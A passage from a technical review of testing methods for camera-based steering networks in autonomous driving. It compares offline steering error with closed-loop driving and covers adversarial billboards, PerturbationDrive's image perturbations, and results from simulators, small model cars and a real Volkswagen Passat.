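Baresi and colleagues asked people to judge whether pairs of original and redrawn images showed the same road. At least two thirds of the raters agreed on 87 of the 108 pairs:

| | Raters: same road | Raters: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports this as a 3% rate of wrongly accepted images, calculated as a share of all 87 pairs. A tester needs the share of accepted images that are wrong, which is 3 of 51, or about 6%. The raters also judged images from the diffusion models, not from the small GANs that imitate them.

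The correct steering may change with the weather, even if the road looks the same. DeepRoad tested two conditions, rain and snow, and Baresi and colleagues excluded both because a slippery road can require different steering. This objection seems stronger for speed and braking than for steering. On a gentle bend, the steering angle depends mostly on the shape of the road as long as the tyres grip. But in heavy snow, a sensible driver may follow the tracks of other cars instead of the hidden lane markings.

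Studies of image classifiers show that the assumption that the correct answer stays the same can fail badly. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) gave images from five test generators to 220 human raters. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the possible labels, so an unrealistic image can still be valid. They then asked whether each valid image still had its original label.

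The generator Sinvad changes the internal description that a generative model turns into an image. The raters found 90% of its house-number images valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so most of the classifier's supposed errors on these images were not evidence of a fault. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label. The same problem in driving would be a believable snowy image in which the road bends the opposite way from the original.

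Riccio and Tonella found a different cause of invalid images for each type of generator. Tools that edit pixels directly can change too many pixels, as DeepXplore's lighting change sometimes did. Generative models can produce meaningless mixtures if a search moves their internal description of an image too far from the values seen in training. Tools that first convert an image into a simplified drawing can produce invalid images if the drawing represents the original poorly.

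Two automatic checks agreed with the human raters 78% of the time. Like DeepRoad's checking tool, both measure how closely an image resembles the training data, so neither can detect when a digit changes from 5 to 1 or a left bend becomes a right bend. The road comparison in Baresi and colleagues' check is much better suited to steering, but it could miss a lane marking that moves within the road surface.

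Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, reduce the problem by generating each image from its correct labels. Their simulator produces a map of which pixels show road, cars or buildings, and a GAN turns the map into a realistic image of a European street. They used these images to test a network that labels the objects in a scene, and retraining the network on them raised its accuracy by eight percentage points. The GAN may still produce an image that does not match the map, so they also try to filter out irrelevant images.

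### Edited images and generated worlds in 2026

Newer image editors have not settled the validity question. *CLAP* (2026), a method for adapting end-to-end driving models to particular stretches of road, uses one to add rain or dusk to real driving images. It prompts the editor to keep the road geometry and lane markings, and uses the recorded path as the correct answer for the new image. *AutoAWG* (2026) converts whole driving videos to bad weather, guiding the generator with details from the original so that existing annotations remain usable.

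In contrast, *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that newer image editors, including NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1, did not reliably preserve the content of scenes inside a car in preliminary trials. An editor may therefore change the road even when prompted not to, so the edited images still need to be checked.

Another approach is to test whether a model follows a traffic rule, so that the exact steering angle matters less. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that outputs steering and acceleration. One rule is that a car should not steer left when another vehicle is within 7 metres in the lane to its left. An image editor changes something irrelevant to the rule, such as the background.

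The experiments used 100 starting images for each rule and 10 edited versions of each image. On some images, changing only the background made the model break the rule against steering left when a vehicle is on the left. Changing the colour of a nearby vehicle to blue, green or teal consistently made the model break the rule against accelerating towards it. Small changes to the road matter less here than in DeepRoad, as long as the rule still applies. But if the editor removes the vehicle on the left, steering left may be safe.

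When a change is supposed to alter the correct response, people can label the new images. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserted 50 types of obstacle into 29 road scenes, and three reviewers decided which actions would be acceptable, such as slowing down and moving slightly to the right. In blind ratings, the edited images averaged 4.31 for realism and 4.47 for plausibility, compared with 4.58 and 4.63 for real ones. Models also ranked in a similar order on the edited and real images, with a correlation of 0.93. This agreement is stronger evidence of validity than realistic appearance alone, though it concerns high-level actions and not steering angles.

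World models generate the whole drive, producing new video in response to the car's actions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a system that feeds such video to Xiaomi's driving software for closed-loop testing. Baresi and colleagues warn that such simulators can show collisions that would not happen in reality, because their networks have learned only an approximation of physics.

In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose counting a generated failure only after checking that it is plausible, relevant and not a duplicate. Of 1,219 apparently dangerous events from a traffic simulator, they classified 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a broken link in the road map rather than by a fault in the driving system. They also requested 360 drives from DriveArena, which generates camera images in response to the car's movements. It completed 97% of the 5-second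 drives but only 72% of the 7.5-second ones. The incomplete drives are not evidence that the driving systems are unsafe. Nor does completing a drive prove that the requested rain or fog looked real.

*Cam2Sim* rebuilds in simulation a street that a test car has driven. Its validation used a recording of an unmarked urban road with three bends and parked cars that narrowed the lane. The rebuilt street offers less variety than a generated one, but testers can compare the simulated drive with the real one.

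## Does a wrong steering angle on one image mean the car leaves its lane?

DeepXplore, DeepTest, VeriVis and DeepRoad all report wrong steering angles on recorded images. None of them used those angles to steer a car, so we can't know from their counts how many of the errors would have been dangerous. At 30 km/h, a car whose camera takes 20 images per second moves only about 40 centimetres between images, so one wrong angle may do no harm. But a slight bias on every image can carry the car into the wrong lane.

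Suppose a car with a 3-metre wheelbase is travelling at 30 km/h with its front wheels pointing 1 degree too far left. By the drift formula given earlier, it is 20 centimetres off course after one second, 80 centimetres after two, and 1.5 metres after 2.7 seconds. If the 1-degree error instead switches between left and right every tenth of a second, the car is only about 5 centimetres off course after 2.7 seconds. The average size of the steering error and its mean squared error (MSE) are the same in both cases.

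The calculation leaves out the model's own corrections. NVIDIA trained DAVE-2 to steer back when the car is off centre, and a model that does this well can keep the car in its lane despite a steady bias. If it steers back by 1 degree for every half metre of drift, a 1-degree bias only makes the car settle half a metre to one side. Whether small errors add up depends on how well the model recovers. Ordinary recordings hardly test recovery, because a human driver kept the car near the middle of the lane.

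### Prediction error and completed trips

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well offline error predicts driving. They trained 45 steering models in the simulator CARLA, varying the training data, network depth and training method. They saved each model at several stages of training and had each version attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training data.

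Among the better half of these versions, the correlation between the MSE and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Leaving out the worse half tends to weaken a correlation, but developers usually have to choose between fairly good models, so the low figure is the relevant one for them.

The correlation depended heavily on the choice of test images. Adding images from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right raised it to 0.77. It was 0.54 on recordings in which the simulator's expert driver was pushed off course and had to recover. Both kinds of image test recovery because they show the road from positions or angles that rarely occur in careful driving.

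Two of the models had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief mistake at a turn, which hardly changed its average error. A car can therefore leave the road because of a brief mistake as well as slow drift. Codevilla and colleagues also found that adding up errors over several consecutive images predicted how well a model drove no better than plain absolute error did.

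### Offline tests that missed two thirds of the unsafe drives

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg examined whether models that fail in closed-loop tests also show warning signs in offline tests. Their first paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, covered Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 simulated scenarios. In the extended study, Ul Haq and colleagues added Komanda, the winner of the Udacity challenge, and used 90 scenarios. They chose the scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as snow and a curved road, occurred at least once.

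The team ran each scenario twice in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. For the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove the route, and the team compared the model's steering angles on the resulting images with the angles the simulator had calculated from the road. They averaged the absolute error over the drive and judged an average of 2.5 degrees or more unacceptable. For the closed-loop test, the model steered the car. The team measured the car's greatest distance from the lane centre and judged a distance of about one metre or more unacceptable.

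| Model | Both tests acceptable | Only the drive unacceptable | Only the offline result unacceptable | Both unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Of the 224 unacceptable drives, the offline test missed 150, or 67%. In one published example, the steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

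Large offline errors, in contrast, almost always came with an unacceptable drive. The first study found no exceptions, and the extended one found two. In those two drives, the car came within a few centimetres of the one-metre limit, and the team thinks it would have crossed the limit on a longer road. However, 83% of all the drives were unacceptable, so picking scenarios at random would already have been right 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the offline test.

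The number of failed drives was high partly because the models had learned from real, sunny footage, while the scenarios included simulated snow, rain and fog. The team had checked beforehand that simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on simulated scenes was within 2.5 degrees of the error on comparable real footage in over 95% of cases, but for Chauffeur this held in only 66%.

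The share of missed failures also depends on the scenarios. For Chauffeur, it was 41% in the first study (17 of 41) and 79% in the second (57 of 72).

It also depends on the 2.5-degree limit, which is hard to justify. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated this limit as the steering error that would take a car at 30 km/h one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. That is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but turning the front wheels makes it follow a curve. By the drift formula, a constant error of 2.5 degrees at the wheels moves the car about 3.7 metres in that time, and 0.7 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. If the 2.5 degrees refer to the steering wheel instead, the car drifts only about 25 centimetres.

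The offline limit was therefore either much looser or much stricter than the driving limit it was supposed to match. If it was looser, a stricter one would have caught some of the missed failures. The team reports that halving the limit still left many disagreements, but doesn't say how many.

### A replication that found close agreement

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the first of these studies and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had three criticisms of its design:

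- **Unlike images.** The first study paired real and simulated scenes by their steering angles, so a pair could look quite different.
- **The wrong reference.** The autopilot stayed in its lane, so its images and steering angles did not show what the model saw, or should have done, once it had begun to drift.
- **Averaging over the whole drive.** A long stretch of good driving can hide the errors just before a failure. If a model is off by 0.5 degrees for 27 seconds and then by 5 degrees for 3 seconds, its average error is 0.95 degrees, well under the limit.

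For the new experiment, they used a radio-controlled model car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for each setting. All four models could drive without leaving the track, so the team made them fail by adding noise, blur, fog and other image perturbations during the drive.

They then looked only at the 63 images from the three seconds before the car left the road. For each one, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering in that image as the reference. The limit for the average error was again 0.1 on the steering scale, which Ul Haq and colleagues had interpreted as 2.5 degrees. Each model had 18 failing and 18 normal scenarios.

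| Model and setting | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulator | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Autumn, model car | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, model car | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

(The paper's results table lists two missed failures for Chauffeur on the model car, but its own totals and the text both point to none.)

When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole laps in the simulator, as the first study had done, they missed 20 of 36 failures according to their table, or 26 according to the percentages in their text. When they looked at only the last three seconds and used better-matched references, they missed two. This is good evidence that the original scoring method hid many large errors, but the team changed the time span and the references together, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

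Both studies found similar average steering errors on real and simulated images. Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to translate real images into simulated ones, which gave much closer pairs, and the averages again differed by less than 0.1. The first study had hardly any false alarms, but there were nine on the model car, and the ones the team examined came from differences in driving style. In one case the model began to steer left a few images before the human did, which counted as a large error although the car was safe.

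However, the new method can't replace closed-loop testing, because it needs a closed-loop test. Testers can select the last three seconds before a failure only after the car has failed, and the images from those seconds exist only because the model steered the car there. Ul Haq and colleagues asked whether errors on someone else's drive predict a failure, while Stocco and colleagues asked whether large errors occur just before one. Large errors can occur before nearly every failure even if errors on someone else's drive often don't predict one.

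The replication also left out the hardest cases, which are drives where a perturbation shifts the steering a little but does no harm. Every drive with a perturbed image ended in failure, and every normal drive used unchanged images, so a test that only detected whether an image had been altered would have scored perfectly. A useful offline test has to separate harmless perturbations from those that make a car leave the road.

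### Billboards that change the steering angle

Roadside billboards allow a more direct comparison between steering angles and the car's path. The picture on a billboard should not affect the steering, so any large change is an error. Two teams searched for pictures that would change the steering as much as possible. One measured the steering angles on recorded images, and the other measured a simulated car's path.

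Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, looked for a single billboard picture that misleads a model throughout the car's approach, from many distances and angles. They tested Epoch and three versions of DAVE-2 on recorded scenes. They then printed pictures for a real 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a straight campus road.

The team had no self-driving car, so a person drove past the billboard at 20 mph. The team then ran a DAVE-2 model on the video and compared its steering with and without the picture. The six tests used one picture meant to push the steering left and one meant to push it right, each in sunny, cloudy and dusk conditions. The average change in steering angle ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees. With a blank white billboard, the model steered almost straight ahead.

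Zhou and colleagues also found that the error exceeded 19.8 degrees on 268 of 900 images. Every image in one of the dusk tests was over this limit, while two of the six tests had none. If the six videos were about equally long, that one dusk test accounted for more than half of the 268.

They derived the limit of 19.8 degrees from a distance of one metre, the point at which NVIDIA had counted an intervention:

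distance off track = speed × time × sin(steering error)

At 20 mph, a steering error of 19.8 degrees would move the car one metre sideways in a third of a second, or ten images, if the car were already pointing that far off course. The calculation by Ul Haq and colleagues makes the same assumption. The drift formula gives only about half a metre in that time. For a car with a 3-metre wheelbase at these speeds, the simpler calculation overstates the drift from errors shorter than about 0.7 seconds and understates it from longer ones.

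The limit is also based on ten bad images in a row, but the count of 268 includes every individual image with an error above that limit. The count therefore measures large angle errors, and the number of times a car would have left its lane could be much lower.

### Billboards that change the car's path

von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, tested the same idea with the model in control. They trained a DAVE-2 network to drive in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, and counted how often a billboard made the car leave the road or crash.

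They explain that an error on one image tends to fade because the car can turn its wheels only so far between two images, and the model soon receives dozens of new ones. A billboard picture designed for a whole recorded approach also loses its effect once it steers the car off the recorded path, because the car then sees the billboard from positions that the search did not cover. This could not happen in DeepBillboard's road test because the human driver kept the car on course.

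DeepManeuver therefore runs the search and the simulation together, so that the search accounts for where the car has moved. The team compared it with their own version of DeepBillboard on three stretches of road, using pictures with three levels of detail to push the car left or right. They tested 50 billboards for each combination, with 10 drives per billboard. The table gives the average share of drives in which the car left the road.

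| Road and direction of the push | DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.2% | 25.9% |
| Straight, right | 99.1% | 95.9% |
| Right-hand bend, left | 8.9% | 22.9% |
| Right-hand bend, right | 22.8% | 91.9% |
| Left-hand bend, left | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Left-hand bend, right | 25.3% | 40.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 46.9% |

DeepManeuver's average was 20.7 percentage points higher than DeepBillboard's, but following the car's changing position does not explain all of that lead. DeepManeuver also added random noise to the images during its search and used extra images of the undisturbed drive. When DeepBillboard was given both features, the lead shrank to 8.6 points. DeepBillboard did better at pushing the car off to the left on the right-hand bend with the most detailed pictures, succeeding in 17.6% of drives compared with DeepManeuver's 3.4%.

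In the same experiment, the size of the steering error was a poor predictor of the outcome. With the least detailed pictures on the straight road, DeepBillboard shifted the steering to the right by 0.20 on average, where 1 is full lock, and the car left the road in 99% of drives. On the right-hand bend, the average shift was almost twice that, at 0.37, but the car left the road in only 47% of drives. The shape of the road and the timing of the error evidently matter as much as its size.

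Small steering errors could also move the car a long way. In a separate test, von Stein and colleagues looked for pictures that would make the car change lanes. About half of the drives came within one metre of their target, and the average steering error was low. An offline test for large errors could easily have missed these pictures.

On the straight road, pushing the car right nearly always worked, but pushing it left usually failed. The team suspects this is because the training track had five right-hand bends and only one left-hand bend. If so, the success rates depend as much on this particular network as on the billboards, and the team expects lower rates against a better network.

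The numbers for DeepBillboard may also be too low. Its published code did not run, so von Stein and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and they started the search from a grey picture instead of the gold one used in the original road test. Neither team tested a printed billboard on a car that steers itself. Zhou and colleagues used a real billboard, but a person drove the car, and von Stein and colleagues tested DeepManeuver on a self-steering car only in simulation. Both teams searched for the worst picture, so their results don't show how often an ordinary advertisement would mislead a model.

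### What offline tests are useful for

Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules that predict when offline and closed-loop tests will agree, so that a developer could skip the closed-loop tests in those cases. They based the rules on the 32 settings of their scenarios, such as the weather and the type of road, and ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. The best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time, and it applied only to Chauffeur. Rules for one model did not work for the others, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model, which would take more simulation time than it saved.

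Offline tests are more useful for choosing between versions of a model, if the measure is good. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 such comparisons. The version with the lowest MSE drove best in six of them, while the version with the smallest share of images on which the error exceeded 10% of the correct angle drove best in ten. The second measure is stricter on straight roads, where the correct angle is close to zero and a small error matters more.

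More recent work suggests that offline error is an even poorer guide to driving in harder traffic. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used 36 longer routes in CARLA and counted collisions and traffic violations as well as completed trips. They found an even weaker link between offline error and driving than earlier studies had. Part of the reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful, so the few difficult moments hardly affect the average error. The size of an error also doesn't reflect what is around the car. Steering too far left may be harmless on an empty road but cause a collision if there is a car in the next lane.

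Aich and colleagues address this by giving more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the network several times with random neurons switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. The weighting improved the error measure's correlation with driving by more than 13% in simulation, and by even more on a small radio-controlled car. The measure combines several kinds of error using weights they tuned, so the gain could be smaller for other models and roads.

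A large steering error found by DeepTest or a similar tool is therefore a good reason to run the same scene in a simulator, but it doesn't yet prove danger, as the false alarms on the model car show. A low average error is much weaker evidence of safety than a large error is of danger. The offline tests in PreScan passed 150 drives that went wrong, and Lambertenghi and colleagues found on a full-size car that perturbations with little offline effect could still cause failures. Offline results can help developers discard poor models and find scenes worth testing, but they can't show that a model will keep a car in its lane.

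Ul Haq and colleagues make an exception for systems that only warn the driver, for which they expect offline tests to be sufficient. These systems don't steer the car, so their errors can't build up from one image to the next.

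## PerturbationDrive: the same perturbations in simulators and on a real car

Offline error poorly predicts whether a car will stay in its lane, so testing image perturbations is more informative while the model is driving. PerturbationDrive is a software library that perturbs each camera image before passing it to the steering model, which drives using the perturbed image. A group at the Technical University of Munich and the research institute fortiss first used it in two simulators. In 2026 they used it on a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street, so we can roughly compare the effects of the same perturbations in simulation and on the road.

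### Choosing the perturbations

Lambertenghi and colleagues collected the 38 perturbation types for their 2025 benchmark by searching two research databases. They ranked the 2,943 resulting papers by citations and date, read from the top, and stopped after ten papers in a row added no new perturbation.

Rotation was one of the six types dropped from the benchmark, because a large rotation can turn the road upside down. That reason doesn't apply to tilts of 2 or 3 degrees, but the benchmark leaves those out too, even though VeriVis had found many violations with small tilts.

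PerturbationDrive excludes CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, because it works only on images like those it was trained on. Zoom blur was too slow, at 96 milliseconds per image. The faster of the two simulators produces 30 images per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each. With a slower perturbation, the model would be steering from old images, and a crash might be due to the delay instead of the perturbation.

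The highest of the five severities depends on the point at which a person can no longer make out the scene. For the 2026 version of the tool, Leonhard and colleagues had three people judge that point independently and based the limit on their agreement. For effects that move across the image, such as smoke or falling snow, severity is the opacity of the overlay, from 20% to 100%.

### Success rates in two simulators

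The benchmark's steering model was a version of DAVE-2 that also controls the throttle. The team trained one copy in Udacity's simulator and another in the Donkey Car simulator, which imitates a small radio-controlled car. Each copy then drove ten roads, from straight to winding, at all five severities, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Without perturbations, both copies completed all ten roads.

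The next table averages the success rates within each family of perturbations.

| Family | Udacity | Donkey Car | Hardest perturbation in Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87% | 99% | JPEG artefacts, 66% |
| Blur and focus | 91% | 96% | Motion blur, 84% |
| Weather and light | 67% | 86% | Snow, 30% |
| Distortion | 77% | 96% | Sample pairing, 54% |
| Shift and scaling | 45% | 55% | Shift, 20% |
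| Graphic patterns | 84% | 82% | Splatter, 58% |
| Colour and tone | 62% | 75% | False colour, 24% |

(Sample pairing blends one region of the image into another, and false colour swaps or inverts the colour channels.)

Gaussian noise, which looks like the grain in images from a poor sensor, was fairly harmless, with success rates of 86% in Udacity and 98% in Donkey Car. Shifting the image was among the most harmful changes, though in some of those failures the model may have been steering to correct a position error that did not exist.

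About a quarter of the failures in each simulator were timeouts. When the team increased the colour saturation in Donkey Car, 27 of 50 drives failed, all because the car was too slow. NVIDIA's original DAVE-2 could not cause this kind of failure because it controls only the steering. Because timeouts count as failures, the success rates understate how well the benchmark model stayed in its lane.

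The perturbations that were most dangerous often differed between the two simulators. Snow cut the success rate to 30% in Udacity but to 96% in Donkey Car. With a change in contrast, the rate was 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to the physics, since Udacity simulates wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly according to the commands. That could explain why one simulator is harder overall, but it doesn't easily explain why the order of the perturbations changes. It seems likelier that the order changes because the two copies of the model learned from different-looking images.

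The order of the most harmful perturbations changed again for SegFormer, a network that labels the objects in a scene. Gaussian noise cut its accuracy score by about a third, while snow hardly affected it. A developer therefore can't assume that the perturbations that are dangerous for one network are also dangerous for another.

This is a problem for the evolutionary search that Leonhard and colleagues added to the 2026 tool. The search keeps the most harmful combinations of road, perturbation and severity and varies them to find worse ones. It works best if neighbouring values have similar effects, so the team ranked 49 perturbations by how much they harmed DAVE-2 in 2,450 simulated scenarios. The ranking is a sensible starting point for DAVE-2, but the order may be wrong for a different model. The search would then be less efficient, although any failures it found would still be valid.

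### Small cars and their simulated copies

If two simulators give conflicting results, at least one of them is wrong about how a real car would behave. Before the Passat study, researchers had compared simulation with reality mainly on small radio-controlled cars, which can crash without hurting anyone.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used the same kind of model car, track and simulated copy as in their later replication study. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each setting, then had every model drive one lap under each of 19 perturbations at five severities. They scored each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it got back on.

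Of the 285 combinations, 165 (58%) had the same score in both settings. The real car did worse in 76 and the simulated one in 44. The gap was largest for some kinds of change, such as blur, where DAVE-2 completed 15 of 25 laps without leaving the track in the simulator but only 7 of 25 on the real track. With changes to brightness, contrast or saturation, it completed 7 of 15 in the simulator and 1 of 15 on the real track. Epoch was an exception and did slightly better overall on the real track than in the simulator.

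Adversarial patterns, which are pixel changes calculated to mislead a particular network, worked less well on the real car than in the simulator. They made Chauffeur fail 8 of 12 laps in the simulator and none on the real track. A real camera adds noise, which probably disrupts these finely tuned patterns.

The team also looked for a way to run fewer physical tests. Of 86 drives that had succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. The team would have found 21 of those failures by repeating on the real car only the half of the drives in which the model's steering predictions had been most uncertain. The four missed failures were all serious ones in which the car left the track and did not return.

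A simulator can differ from reality in the images it produces or in the way its car moves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the effects of these two differences. They trained a DAVE-2 model on real images to steer a small car around obstacles, then tested it in four ways: entirely in simulation, on the real car with simulated images, on the real car with virtual obstacles pasted into its real images, and on the real car with real obstacles. The table gives the number of failed runs.

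| Test | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated images | Real car, virtual obstacles | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced five false alarms on the bend and missed all three failures in the unfamiliar room. Using the real car with simulated images did not help, so the errors on the bend came from the images rather than the car's movement. Pasting virtual obstacles into real images gave the right result every time. The numbers are small, and a model trained partly on simulated images might have handled the simulator better. Still, the result favours tests that start from real camera images, like those in the Passat study.

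Using more than one simulator may also help. In the lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) reports that when DAVE-2 was driving, results from two general-purpose simulators had correlations of 0.46 and 0.50 with those from the small car's simulated copy. Combining the two simulators' results raised the correlation to 0.66. These figures don't show how well the combination predicts a real car's results, because the comparison was with another simulation.

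Carmakers report closer agreement between simulators and real cars for newer systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that six versions of the company's driving model ranked the same in its learned simulator as in real vehicles, with correlations of strength 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. Six versions is a small sample, and a simulator that ranks versions of one system well can still give the wrong failure rate for each.

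### Perturbing the camera of a Volkswagen Passat

Controlled tests of end-to-end models on real roads are rare. *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator benchmark built from real intersections, gives two reasons for not attempting them. Traffic never repeats exactly, so two models never face the same situation, and making a research model run safely on a car's own computers takes a lot of engineering.

In their 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues kept the driving scenario simple enough to repeat. The test street is 450 metres long, with three bends, no junctions and no lane markings. Parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane, so the model has to identify the drivable area and steer around them. The Passat always drove at 20 km/h. For the perturbation tests, it drove a shorter route that starts 70 metres down the street and includes two of the bends.

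A program on the car's computer received each camera image, perturbed it and sent it to the steering model. It had 33 milliseconds per image, during which the car moved 18 centimetres. Five perturbations took too long, including fog at 288 milliseconds and moving rain at 40, so the study has no road results for the two weather effects that DeepTest used. Water drops on the lens, snow, frost, smoke and sun glare were fast enough.

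The paper's method section and results table list 41 camera perturbations, but the text of the results uses a total of 42. If the total is 41, the car drove with 36 of them.

The team began each perturbation at severity 5. If the car completed the route, they moved on to the next perturbation, and if it failed, they lowered the severity until it succeeded. This saves a lot of driving, but it assumes that a weaker perturbation is never worse. That is doubtful for the filter that draws the outlines of objects over the image, because offline error with this filter was larger at low severities. The car completed the route with the filter at severity 5, so the team did not test it at severity 1.

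Of the 36 perturbations, 15 caused at least one failure. The results table lists 36 failed runs:

| Failure | What happened | Runs | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic start | The steering swung too wildly for the drive to begin | 12 | Snowflakes, sample pairing, cutout, splatter, smoke |
| Oversteer | The car turned too sharply | 12 | JPEG artefacts, glass blur, object overlays, frost, pixelation, posterisation |
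| Collision | The car touched an obstacle, typically a parked car | 7 | False colour, frost, high-pass filter |
| Understeer | The car turned too little in a bend | 5 | Sun glare, cutout, darkness |
| Out of road | The car drifted off a straight | 0 | None |

A third of the failures happened before the car had properly set off. These are probably the least dangerous, since a car could easily detect such wild steering and remain stopped. But these tests applied the perturbation from the start. If splatter hit the camera at 20 km/h instead, the same wild steering would occur in a moving car.

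The other failures clustered mostly around the bends in the middle of the route and near parked cars towards the end. A perturbation that was harmless on this route might therefore cause a failure on a street with a tighter bend.

### Offline error compared with the result on the road

The team also applied every perturbation to a two-minute recording of the street and compared the model's steering with its steering on the unchanged images. They measured steering as the angle of the steering wheel, in radians. The table shows the typical size of the error as the square root of the MSE, converted to degrees. The MSE is an average over all five severities, while the last column describes the drive at severity 5.

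| Perturbation | Average MSE | Typical error at the steering wheel | Drive at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 18° | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 18° | Oversteer after 72% |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.35 | 34° | Oversteer |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 46° | Completed |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 51° | Completed |
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 93° | Erratic start |

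The high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes smooth areas, caused only an eighth as much offline error as the raindrops, but it led to a collision while the raindrops did no harm. Averaging the error over the five severity levels doesn't explain this, because the filter's error was about the same at every level.

One possible reason is that the filter's errors were mostly in the same direction. By the drift formula, a constant error of 18 degrees at the steering wheel, or about 1.2 degrees at the front wheels, moves a car at 20 km/h about a metre sideways in three seconds if the model doesn't correct it. The larger errors caused by raindrops may have alternated between left and right, or occurred where the car had room to drift. The paper does not break the errors down by direction or location, so this is only a guess.

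The car sometimes drove poorly even when it completed the route. With histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast, it reached the end but had the highest steering jitter of any perturbation. The average cross-track error in the completed runs ranged from 0.35 to 1.29 metres, assuming the unit is metres, but the same model averaged 1.18 metres on the full street without any perturbation. The paper gives no unperturbed baseline for the shorter route, so we can't tell how much of the deviation the perturbations caused.

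Across all perturbations and severities, offline MSE had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate. None of the five worst cases by offline MSE were among the five worst by failure rate.

The zero overlap probably overstates the weakness of offline testing. The results table shows one outcome for each perturbation and severity, so each case's failure rate can apparently only be 0% or 100%. Dozens of cases therefore tie for the highest failure rate, and the selection of the worst five depends on how the team broke the tie.

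In the table, six of the perturbations that ran on the car had an average MSE above 1, and all six caused failures. Nine of the 30 with a lower MSE also caused failures. On this street, a large offline error reliably predicted failure, but a small one didn't rule it out. The earlier simulator study by Ul Haq and colleagues had a similar result.

The usual error measures have a similar weakness when applied to newer driving models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight end-to-end methods and found no significant correlation between the average error of their planned paths and how well they drove in simulation. A score that also included collisions and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving performance. Such a score needs a planned path and information about the surroundings, and DAVE-2 provides neither.

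### Simulators compared with the street

Because the Passat study took its perturbations and severities from PerturbationDrive, its results can be set beside those of the 2025 benchmark.

| Perturbation | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car | Highest severity the Passat completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% | 5 |
| Snow | 30% | 96% | 5 |
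| Contrast | 90% | 52% | 5 |
| Pixelation | 96% | 98% | 4 |
| Splatter | 58% | 66% | 3 |
| JPEG artefacts | 66% | 98% | 2 |
| Cutout | 84% | 66% | 2 |
| False colour | 24% | 82% | 2 |

The simulator results matched those on the real car for some of the most and least harmful perturbations. In the simulators and on the Passat, zigzag lines were harmless and splatter caused problems. But snow was one of the worst perturbations in Udacity and harmless on the Passat, and JPEG artefacts had little effect in Donkey Car but made the Passat fail from severity 3.

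Excluding brightness, which the Passat study split into brighter and darker images, eight of the perturbations that both studies tested made the Passat fail. With these eight, the simulator models completed an average of 67% of their drives in Udacity and 85% in Donkey Car. For the perturbations that the Passat handled at severity 5, the averages were about 81% and 90%. The simulator results were therefore a weak indicator of which perturbations would make the car fail on the road.

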